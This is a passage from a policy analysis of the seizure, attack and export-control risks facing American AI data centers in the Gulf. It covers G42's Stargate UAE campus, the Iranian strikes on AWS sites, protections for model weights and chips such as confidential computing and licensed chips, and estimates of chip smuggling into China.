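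G42, an Emirati company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 is building the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE that will cost about $30 billion. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it, and EnterpriseAM lists Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as the other partners.

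A decree nationalizing the campus would gain the government little, since G42, a company under its national security adviser, already leads the project. The government could get more by replacing the American operators or demanding some of their computing time. G42 might present either move as an ordinary business dispute. Neither would probably appear in the expropriation records, because no foreign owner would have lost the building.

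The UAE has a lot to lose from a break with Washington. Its favorable license terms for chips depend on the US government's goodwill, and Al Dhafra Air Base, near the site, hosts American troops. The UAE is also investing in Stargate's data centers in the United States. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reports that G42 has four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE. If the UAE seized American chips, Washington could freeze G42's larger stock in the United States.

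The business ties are still growing. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI, G42 and the state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership to use OpenAI's models in oil production, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UAE would now lose more if these ties broke down, but its government also has another reason to want secure access to the models.

The main uncertainty is China. If Chinese suppliers could one day replace American ones, the UAE would lose less by seizing a site. China's chips are less advanced, but China controls their export less tightly. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, and G42 got rid of its Chinese technology under American pressure, but CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes the Gulf states as still hedging between the two powers. For now, they depend heavily on the United States. Natasha Ahmed of the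 Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says they will find this dependence hard to reduce because their computing infrastructure still relies mainly on American technology (Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*).

The risk of open seizure over the next five years looks closer to the top row of the table than the bottom. This judgment is based on incentives, and a change of leadership in either country could overturn it. Pressure for a larger Emirati share of the computing power seems much more likely than seizure, especially once more of the campus is running.

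So far there is little to seize. Construction of Stargate UAE began in 2025, and G42's data center division has said the first 200 megawatts will arrive in the last quarter of 2026. But by mid-September OpenAI had not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. OpenAI had been expected to take a fifth of the full campus. It told Reuters it was making good progress with the UAE.

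The plan for the remaining 4 gigawatts is also changing because of the war with Iran. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, based on six unnamed sources, says the campus will probably become a network of sites across the country instead of a single site of 10 square miles. Some sites could be underground, and the most sensitive data could be stored inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

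Spreading the chips across several sites would protect them from Iran but not from the UAE, since every site would still be under the same government. American officials might also find several sites harder to inspect than one. In November the head of cyber security for the UAE government said that data centers "have to be secured as sovereign assets" (Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026)). He was talking about protection from attack, but a government that regards a site as critical to the nation also has a reason to intervene if it thinks the operator might leave.

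### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. The state therefore already controls the local partner, as it does in Abu Dhabi. CSIS reports that the United States approved exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to both Humain and G42 in late 2025, provided the companies met strict security and reporting requirements.

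American cloud companies are also building in Saudi Arabia. In October EnterpriseAM reported that Microsoft planned to open its Saudi data center region to customers in November, and that Amazon planned to provide up to 50 megawatts in the kingdom's first AI zone by 2028. If an American company owns the site, the government could expropriate it in the ordinary way, so the older records are a better guide here than they are for the Abu Dhabi campus.

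The Saudi government has shown that it can obtain property without passing a law. In 2017 it detained several hundred princes and businessmen, many of them in a Riyadh hotel, in what it called a campaign against corruption. It later said it had recovered more than 400 billion riyals (about $107 billion) in settlements. Most of the owners were Saudis, whom no foreign government was going to defend, so the episode is better evidence of how the government might take a data center than of how likely it is to take one from Microsoft.

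Saudi Arabia has kept closer economic ties to China than Washington would like, but it also relies on American weapons and wants American chips. Its incentives look similar to the UAE's, but it has less leverage over American companies for now because it hosts less of their AI equipment.

### Capture of Taiwan's chip plants

For an analyst comparing data center sites, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is mainly a risk to the supply of future chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, and China claims the island. Capturing the plants would not by itself give China a working chip industry, because they need machines from the Dutch company ASML, chemicals and parts from several countries, and thousands of skilled engineers, some of whom might flee or refuse to work. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely.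 Fighting could also wreck the plants or cut their power. Most likely, everyone would lose the chips, including China. That would hurt the United States more than China if American companies depended on the chips more.

### The Iranian strikes

Only one of the five events, destruction by an enemy, has certainly happened to large American data centers abroad. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Brookings describes structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from the fire suppression systems. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

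A second AWS site in Bahrain suffered damage in April. AWS groups its data centers into "availability zones" of one or more data centers each, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The damage in Bahrain was worse for customers than the first strike because it spread to more than one zone, and AWS said it exceeded what its services could withstand, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

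More than six months after the first strikes, AWS told customers that it couldn't restore access to its Bahrain services or to one of its three zones in the UAE. Some customers' data couldn't be recovered (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most had already moved their work to other regions, as AWS had advised. AWS said it was replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

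The four sites Iran damaged in two months are a small share of the Gulf's data centers. They make up about 1.7 per cent of the 233 counted by the research firm DC Byte, according to Semafor, or 3.5 per cent of the roughly 115 counted by another firm, Arizton. But all four belonged to the same American company, so an average over the whole region understates the danger to American sites. These figures also come from two months of war, so they shouldn't be treated as typical of every year.

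Iran has since made several threats. In late March the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they might target, including American technology companies and G42. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of what they said was the location of Stargate UAE. In October *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, extended the warning to undersea cables. Later that month the speaker of Iran's parliament told Gulf governments and funds not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that aid military attacks (Mehr News Agency's *Ghalibaf warns regional states against anti-Iran use of AI*).

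The latest threat came on 29 November, when CNN published an interview with Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. He said Iran would attack American data centers in the region if the United States resumed its strikes. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet." He predicted a crisis worse than the one in 1929.

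That prediction is not credible. *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) points out that Rezaei offered no evidence and that Gulf states have shown they can intercept attacks. Analysts who spoke to CNN expected widespread and sustained attacks to seriously damage the region's economies, but not to cause a collapse in the United States (Știrile ProTV, *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*). The narrower threat to damage more data centers is credible because Iran has already damaged some.

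The risk of attack also affects how likely the host government is to seize a data center. A Gulf government under fire needs American air defenses, so it has more to lose from a quarrel with Washington and is less likely to nationalize a data center openly. It is more likely to take temporary control. The AWS outages disrupted some banking, and a government that lost more of its data centers could order the surviving ones to serve its banks, hospitals and army first. When the fighting ended, it might return control to the American operator or find a justification for keeping it.

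## Limiting what a seized data center would be worth

A host government that seized a data center would immediately have the chips, the building and the power supply. It would also have any model weights and customer data stored there, though these might be encrypted. It might lack engineers who know the equipment, since they could leave or refuse to work. Companies abroad supply the software updates and most spare parts, and could stop sending them. The owner may also keep the encryption keys in another country. A company can make a site less valuable to the host by deciding early what to put there and what to keep at home.

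### A 1-gigawatt site over three years

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in August 2025 that a 1-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. The $30 billion reported for Stargate UAE is lower, perhaps because it leaves out some of the chips. Suppose a site costs $50 billion and holds 400,000 B300s, which would use the whole gigawatt at about 2.5 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking.

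Estimates of how often GPUs fail vary widely. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of only 0.45 per cent a year, but Meta reported far more faults when it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, 148 interruptions came from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory:

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9.1 per cent a year

A failure rate of 9 per cent probably overstates permanent failures, since some GPUs work again after a restart. But a site without suppliers would struggle with repairs that are routine elsewhere, so the figure is a reasonable assumption for a seized data center.

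Meanwhile the rest of the world would keep installing chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was growing 2.3-fold a year. If the site starts with 2 per cent of the world's AI computing power and gets no new chips, its position changes like this:

| Years after seizure | Computing power left at the site | World total (start = 1) | Site's share of the world total |
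|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 per cent | 1 | 2.0 per cent |
| 1 | 91 per cent | 2.3 | 0.79 per cent |
| 2 | 83 per cent | 5.3 | 0.31 per cent |
| 3 | 75 per cent | 12.2 | 0.12 per cent |

After three years the site still has three quarters of its computing power, but its share of the world total has fallen by a factor of 16, nearly all because of growth elsewhere. Even if no chip failed, the share would drop to 0.16 per cent, so refusing to sell the host new chips would do more to limit the site's value than refusing to repair the old ones.

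The site could also lose computing power faster, because one broken network switch or coolant pump can stop a whole rack of 72 chips. If it lost 20 per cent of its computing power a year, about half would be left after three years. The new operator could slow the decline by taking parts from failed racks, as Russian airlines did with their leased planes.

A seized data center would lose its dollar value more slowly than its share of the world's computing power. Large cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years. On a five-year schedule, the $35 billion of Nvidia equipment would be worth $14 billion after three years. If the other $15 billion were spent on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, they would still be worth almost $13 billion. The host government could also fill the building with Chinese chips.

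A falling share also does little to reduce the danger if the host can use the site right away. In the first 90 days, at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, the 400,000 chips could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁷ operations, or 140 times the estimated number used to train GPT-4. The host would need people able to run a job of that size, but the first few months are still the most dangerous, and safeguards that take years to work won't help then.

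### Whether to build abroad, and what to put there

*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the research organization GovAI, estimates that a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center would cost about as much to build and run in the UAE as in the United States. Energy is cheaper in the United States, but construction costs more and permits take longer. GovAI calls its estimates provisional because public data are sparse and nobody had yet built a site that large in the UAE. If they are right, a company that builds there takes on the risk of seizure without saving much money.

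Speed may be a better reason than cost to build abroad. GovAI's model leaves out differences in how long it takes to connect a very large site to the grid. Around the end of 2024, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Transformer that the United States could probably build only a few 5-gigawatt data centers by 2030, whereas Gulf states had a record of building power plants quickly. A developer short of computing power might accept equal costs and more risk to get its chips running a year earlier. GovAI also mentions two other possible reasons, subsidies and the business that an investment might open up.

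A company that does build abroad then has to decide what to run there. Training a frontier model puts its newest weights at the site. Serving users also requires a copy of the model's weights on the servers, so it is less risky only if the company limits which models it serves from there. It could run older or smaller models in Abu Dhabi and answer requests for its best model from the United States. The round trip through fiber to New York, about 11,000 km away, would add at least 110 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer, but it could spoil a spoken conversation.

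Keeping the weights out of the country is the most reliable way to protect them, because a government can't seize a file that was never there. It needs no new technology, but the company has to hold to it when customers ask for the best model and the host government may insist on it. BIS has rescinded its only rule on weights, so an American company can probably choose whether to store them in the UAE. Yusuf Mahmood, then at RAND, told Transformer that weights would be significantly harder to secure abroad. Another researcher, Konstantin Pilz, said one reason was that American intelligence agencies could do less to investigate and prevent theft there.

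Customer data is harder to keep out of a data center, because Gulf laws may require companies to store health, financial and government data locally (Hajjaji 2025, *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers*). A host government that seized the site would mostly get data about its own residents and institutions, but it could still learn things they had meant to keep from it.

### Who owns and staffs the site

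An American owner controls who enters the data center, who holds the passwords and who repairs the machines, until the host government takes the site by force. American ownership also gives the US government a clear grievance if that happens. But legal title can't force a government to let property leave the country, as the owners of the aircraft stranded in Russia found.

American ownership is also often incomplete. Hajjaji, a lawyer who advises on such projects, writes that most Gulf data centers stand on land held under long-term use rights rather than owned outright. A state investor in a joint venture may get a veto over important operating decisions. He adds that companies may have an American parent buy the chips so that the parent stays in charge of export compliance.

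A host government that seizes a data center may be unable to operate it if only visiting Americans know how. But Saudi and Emirati rules require companies to hire local nationals, including for a growing number of technical and managerial jobs, and those employees may well keep working after a seizure, willingly or not. A company can meet its quota and still have people abroad perform a few critical tasks, such as releasing encryption keys and approving new software, so that nobody at the site can be forced to do them.

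The US government has raised the question of ownership with G42, the company leading the Abu Dhabi campus. The BIS rule of 10 July, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets G42 and its cloud division Core42 receive advanced chips without a license. If they don't "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep that status.

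The rule doesn't define becoming a US company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found export control experts unsure whether G42 could simply incorporate in an American state or would have to sell a majority stake. They were also unsure whether to take the clause seriously. Some thought the deadline gave Washington a way to reconsider if, for example, the technology reached China, while others saw it as a bargaining chip. G42 told the outlet it would comply with all applicable requirements.

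An American G42 would be subject to American courts, which might deter its managers from cooperating in a seizure, but the servers would still be in Abu Dhabi. One of the company's main selling points is that foreign governments can use its data centers without coming under American law. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American would "fatally compromise" that pitch.

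### Encrypting the weights

If the company has to keep valuable weights at the site, it can encrypt them and hold the key in the United States. Ordinary encryption protects the weights only in storage. A server has to decrypt them to use them, and anyone who controls the server could copy them at that point.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by creating a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read. Nvidia's H100 already supports it. According to Ansari, the chip loads only validly signed software at startup, then uses its built-in secret key to sign a report of what it is running. The company's key server can check this report from abroad and release the decryption key only if the report matches what the company expects.

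After a seizure, the company would stop releasing keys. The weights in a running chip's memory disappear when the power goes off, and the encrypted copy on disk would be useless without the key. The host would therefore have to keep the machines running while it looked for a way to get the weights.

A state would have a good chance of finding a flaw in these protections. Ansari lists a series of successful attacks on Intel's protected areas, and notes that an attacker can also learn secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems by placing a device between the processor and its memory. Their equipment cost less than $1,000. Intel and AMD generally say that their protections are not designed to stop such physical attacks, but a government that seized a data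 center would have physical access to its hardware.

Confidential computing has also been hard to use at scale. Ansari, drawing on earlier work, says it didn't yet cover jobs that run on several GPUs at once, as large models do. Nvidia has since announced a version for Vera Rubin that covers a whole rack. For now, the technology can stop a casual thief but only delay a capable government, so a company shouldn't rely on it to protect its best model.

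### Chips that need permission to run

Protecting the weights still leaves the host with 400,000 working chips. One proposal is to build chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new digital license. In a design from a RAND report that Ansari summarizes, a chip with an expired license would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Another design, by the researcher James Petrie, would put thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit would check the signature on the license, count down an allowance of use, and stop the part of the chip it controls when the allowance reaches zero. Ten thousand such circuits, at 40,000 transistors each, would take up about 0.5 per cent of the transistors on an H100.

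An expiring license would work even if the host cut every cable to the site, because the chips would stop when no new license arrived. The length of the license determines how much computing the host could do before then. With a 30-day license, the site in the example could still perform up to 9 × 10²⁶ operations, or 47 times the estimate for GPT-4. A one-day license would reduce that to less than twice the estimate, but a short failure of the licensing service could then shut down an honest customer.

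No AI chip on the market is known to have this feature. Ansari reports an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. On that schedule, the feature would become common sometime between about 2032 and 2034, too late for the first chips at Stargate UAE.

A state could also try to defeat the licensing system. Altering the circuits inside each chip would be slow and expensive. At $10,000 a chip, for example, altering 400,000 chips would cost $4 billion, which might still be worth paying for a $50 billion site. A flaw that an attacker could exploit through software would be much worse, because the same attack could unlock every chip. Theft of the signing key would also be much worse, because the host could then issue its own licenses.

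With remote disabling, the chips keep running until someone sends a command to stop them. Owners can already do this partly by revoking passwords, deleting encryption keys and shutting down the software that manages the servers. But the command has to reach the site, so a government that planned the seizure would disconnect the site first. It could then reinstall the software and keep using the chips. Remote disabling is more useful against a rental customer, who doesn't control the building.

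### The argument over kill switches

An export license is a one-time decision made before the chips leave. If the chips also needed continuing permission to run, the United States could withhold it after a diversion or a seizure. A host that expected the chips to stop working would have less reason to take them. Supporters of building such controls into chips could also argue that Washington might approve more exports if it could reverse its mistakes.

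Nvidia opposes building kill switches into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." He pointed out that medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars use them. An attacker who learned how to trigger a kill switch could turn all of these off. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) quotes him calling such a feature "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

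Nvidia was also under pressure from China. On 31 July 2025, a few days before Reber's post, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over its H20 chips. According to China Daily (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies "have matured". The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors and hand over supporting documents. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoor that would let anyone control them remotely (Fortune, 2025).

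The reported statements contain no technical evidence that the H20 could be shut down remotely. But even a rumor of a disabling feature led a large customer's government to question the product, so a real one might reduce Nvidia's sales. Nvidia therefore has a commercial reason to object to such a feature, as well as a technical one.

Its technical objection is strongest against a hidden switch in every GPU. It is weaker against an openly disclosed license that applies only to data center chips at a few foreign sites, because an attack on that system wouldn't disable a hospital scanner in Ohio. Such an attack could still shut down a gigawatt of computing power that local hospitals and banks depended on.

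Ansari considers politics the main obstacle, because many states would refuse to let one foreign government switch off their computers. Some researchers propose requiring several governments to agree to a shutdown, though nobody has designed such a system in detail. The host could not have a veto, since it could then block the shutdown after seizing the site. A host that wants secure access to computing power might not accept that.

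### The comparison with ASML's machines

Supporters of remote disabling can point to ASML, whose machines print the circuits on the most advanced chips. Bloomberg reported in 2024, citing unnamed people, that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the machines in Taiwan (South China Morning Post carried the story as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*). The people said ASML had reassured Dutch officials, who had run simulations of an invasion. Both companies declined to comment publicly, according to insideHPC (2024).

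The reported shut-off is part of the regular servicing and updating that the machines need, according to an article in the Bangkok Post. That makes ASML's position much stronger than Nvidia's. Each machine costs more than $200 million, and no other company makes them. An invader who blocked the shut-off command would still soon need ASML's help to keep the machines running. A GPU can run for years without Nvidia servicing it, and a site with 400,000 of them can lose some every day and keep operating.

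The parts of a data center most like ASML's machines are probably its cooling and network equipment, which need specialists and spare parts. But the example suggests the host could get three years of useful work from the chips even with considerable losses.

### Delivering the chips in stages

The United States can limit what the host could seize by sending the chips in batches and approving each batch only after checking the previous one. This needs no new technology. The approval G42 received in late 2025, for example, covered chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, according to Times of AI. At 2.5 kilowatts each, those would use about 88 megawatts of the campus's 5 gigawatts. The UAE's ambassador in Washington announced in May 2026 that the first Nvidia chips had arrived.

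Staged delivery gives less protection with each batch, as the obsolescing bargain predicts, but fast growth in computing power elsewhere helps to offset this. In the example, a host that stopped receiving chips would lose about 60 per cent of its share of the world's computing power in the first year, so it would always have a reason to want the next generation.

The July rule reduced this control. G42 no longer needs a license for each purchase, and the Federal Register text gives agencies of the UAE government the same access. BIS can still remove a company from the approved list, and the April 2027 deadline gives it an occasion to do so. But a government that can buy the best American chips openly also has less to gain from seizing them.

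### Contracts, treaties and insurance

The owner of a seized data center can use legal protections to recover some money, but not the computing power. According to Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, at least 2,608 international investment agreements are in force, and many let a foreign investor bring a claim against the host state before an international tribunal. Most bilateral treaties cover direct expropriation and can also cover indirect forms, such as the arbitrary withdrawal of a permit. Tribunals usually award money and rarely order a state to reverse what it did.

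An American company may not have this protection in the UAE or Saudi Arabia, because the United States has no bilateral investment treaty in force with either. It may be able to gain the protection by investing through a real subsidiary in a country that has such a treaty with the host state. It has to do this before a dispute is foreseeable, since a tribunal may treat a later change of structure as an abuse.

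Claims also take longer to resolve than chips last. In 2011, after local protests, Peru revoked the decree behind a silver project belonging to the Canadian company Bear Creek Mining. A tribunal ruled this an indirect expropriation in November 2017, by which time a server maker's chips from 2011 would have been fully written off. Spain has faced more than fifty claims over cuts to its renewable energy payments, and according to Quinn Emanuel, investors did better when they could show a specific promise from the state. A company building a data center should therefore get written commitments about power, permits and the removal of equipment, which carry more weight than general statements of welcome.

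Contracts can name a place for arbitration, and Hajjaji says investors often choose the Abu Dhabi Global Market or the Dubai International Financial Centre, which have their own courts and use English common law. These zones have good reputations for commercial disputes, but both are in the UAE. A company worried about its host government might prefer arbitration in London or Singapore and an explicit waiver of the state's immunity.

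Political risk insurance pays the owner after a seizure, if the insurer agrees that the event is covered. The aircraft owners waited three years for their ruling against insurers in London. Coverage may also be much smaller than the loss. The US International Development Finance Corporation has offered up to $1 billion, which is 2% of the cost of the example site. Insurance may even lead a company to take more risk, and the government that receives the chips keeps them whether or not the owner is paid.

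### G42's assurance framework

G42 says it can make the chips in its data centers trustworthy by letting the American authorities see where the chips are and how customers use them. In February 2026 it announced its "intent to develop and implement" the Assurance Compute Framework. The framework would check the chips' location and physical control, and keep cryptographic records of how much computing each group of chips does. A "common operating picture" would bring this information together for the authorities.

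These measures build on an older set of controls, the Regulated Technology Environment, which includes restricted access to buildings and systems, staff screening and continuous logging. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, says it grew out of an assurance agreement between the two governments, with advice from Microsoft when Microsoft invested in G42 (The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026)). He also says the easier export terms won't lead G42 to relax its controls.

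Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes a State Department statement that called the environment "already operational" but said that G42 and its American partners were still exploring the common operating picture. An earlier article, DQIndia's *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, describes the common operating picture as already developed.

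Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) praises G42's framework, the Regulated Technology Environment, as proof that strict controls and good performance can go together. The consulting firm discloses that members of its team helped design the framework while working elsewhere. Its main evidence is that G42 has produced strong AI models, including an Arabic language model and a medical model called Med42. That shows only that the computers work. The announcement it cites for Med42 also dates from October 2023, before Microsoft's investment.

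Outsiders can read the export rule, the State Department's statement and G42's description, but there seems to be no published audit, list of chips or record of incidents to check them against. The American authorities may have much more information, and G42 would have good reasons not to publish details that could help an intruder. Public confidence in the framework therefore depends mostly on trusting the two governments and people with an interest in its success.

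Even if it works as described, the framework deals mainly with smuggling and misuse. Alvarez & Marsal organize their approach around four risks: unauthorized access, diversion, forbidden uses and unreliable verification. A takeover by the host government isn't among them. G42 would run the monitoring from inside the UAE, under a chairman who is the government's national security adviser, and in its announcement it mentions no way for the United States to stop the chips from running. If the government took over the site and cut off the reports, Washington would know within hours that something was wrong, but it would have to respond by stopping future shipments.

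## Measuring whether the controls limit China's computing power

The United States has withheld its best AI chips from China since October 2022. China's experience is therefore the main evidence on what withholding chips achieves, whether from a rival or from a Gulf government that has seized a data center. The result is easier to judge once we decide what the controls were supposed to do.

### Four possible aims

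If the aim is that no controlled chip reaches China, the controls have failed. Hao Global's guilty plea is enough to establish that.

A less demanding aim is to leave China with fewer chips than it would otherwise have, and controls can do this even if many chips are smuggled in. Suppose Chinese companies would have bought 3 million chips on an open market, and instead get 600,000 from smugglers. China would still have 2.4 million fewer chips than it would have had without the controls.

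The aim could also be to delay Chinese AI models. Fewer chips should slow developers down, though they can make up some of the difference with better methods, rented chips or distillation.

BIS has described its aim in military terms, but outsiders can hardly measure military use. Military use also takes very few chips. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The 20 H200s that can hold Kimi K3's weights would fit in three servers, too few for any control on shipments to stop. Export controls can limit military use mainly by delaying the next model or limiting how many copies an army can run at once.

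### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody keeps a record of smuggled chips, so researchers have to work from indictments, news reports and assumptions about what those miss.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). If the middle figure was right, smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year, but the share could have been anywhere from 1 to 40 per cent.

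Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle estimate corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips, a lower number because many of them were faster than the H100.

Epoch AI made two separate estimates of chip smuggling, one based on chips leaving the lawful supply chain and the other on chips reaching users in China. For the first, it added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to 282,000 H100-equivalents, including about 141,000 from the Super Micro case and 111,000 from Megaspeed. The Megaspeed figure is especially uncertain because it comes from the difference between the 136,000 or more GPUs the company reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at its sites, and the missing chips may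 not have gone to China.

Epoch AI then adjusted the list for false or exaggerated allegations and for smuggling that nobody detected. It did this by drawing random values for each uncertain number many times over, but a single calculation with middle values shows how the method works. Take three quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the rest, assume that 80 per cent of the result is accurate, and assume that the authorities and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling:

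(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 611,000

Epoch AI's median estimate using this method is about 530,000. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. A rate of 10 per cent gives 1.5 million, and a rate of 80 per cent gives 191,000. Epoch AI based its middle value of 25 per cent partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because it lacked research on anything closer to chip smuggling.

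For its estimate from the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells, as CNAS had done. Reselling the chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise, and the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 of them in 2024. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This method gives an estimate of about 700,000 chips, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

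Combining the two estimates narrowed the range, which is justified only if their errors are independent. They may not be, because both rely on newspaper investigations and some cases appear in both. Agreement with other researchers is also weaker support than it would be if they had worked independently. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but he started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method of counting dealers.

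Customs data provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the $281,000 per server in the Earthmade purchase order, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 11,400 servers, or 91,000 H100s. Some of the gap may come from errors or goods that only passed through Malaysia. But smuggling would produce this sort of mismatch, because an importer has little reason to hide the chips from Chinese customs.

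The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months, after Washington stopped sales of the H20. Epoch AI estimates that this amounts to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, assuming just over half were B200s. At that pace, smuggling would total 176,000 H100-equivalents in a year, well below Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 for all of 2025, but the newspaper could count only the sales it found. Its figure can't be added to the Super Micro total because some servers may be counted in both.

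### Lawful sales and the H200s in Hong Kong

For years China got many more chips legally than from smugglers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about a million Nvidia GPUs reached China legally in 2024, most of them models that Nvidia had weakened to stay under the export thresholds. China imported almost $18 billion worth of one such model, the H20, before the United States restricted it in April 2025, but those chips had only as much computing power as about 220,000 H100s.

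The H200 could have changed this in 2026, since it computes as fast as an H100. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But the Chinese government withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which draws on Reuters. Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 of the chips. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong in November, pending permission to enter the mainland.

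Those 600,000 chips would give China nearly as much computing power as smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's middle estimate. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the remaining obstacle seems to be the Chinese government.

The figure is hard to square with Nvidia's accounts. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. The rest of the Hong Kong stock must have come from other quarters or other sellers, or else the count is too high. (Financial Express also clears up the 25 per cent that the government collects on these sales. It is a tariff on the chips when they enter the United States on their way to China.)

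On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments, but gave no reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts the lost sales at about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, so the company could easily give them up while under scrutiny over its former chief executive.

China's own import restrictions make it harder to attribute its small stock of AI chips to the American controls. In 2026 the United States was willing to license hundreds of thousands of good chips for China, but Beijing mostly refused to let them in.

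### Huawei's output and what limits it

China's main domestic supplier is Huawei, which makes the Ascend series of AI chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends this year, nearly double the 800,000 it made in 2025. Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is much wider:

| 2026 output | Chips | H100-equivalents |
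|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 23 million |

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Even with the assumptions most favorable to Huawei in Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's output would reach 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

The tightest limit is currently the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million units of foreign HBM before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, enough for one to two million Huawei Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. Of the 1.5 million chips it forecasts for 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, so Huawei designed them for the part of a model's work that depends least on memory speed.

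Processors seem to be less of a bottleneck for now. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's leading foundry, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Its baseline forecast for Ascend chips required at most 20,000 of them.

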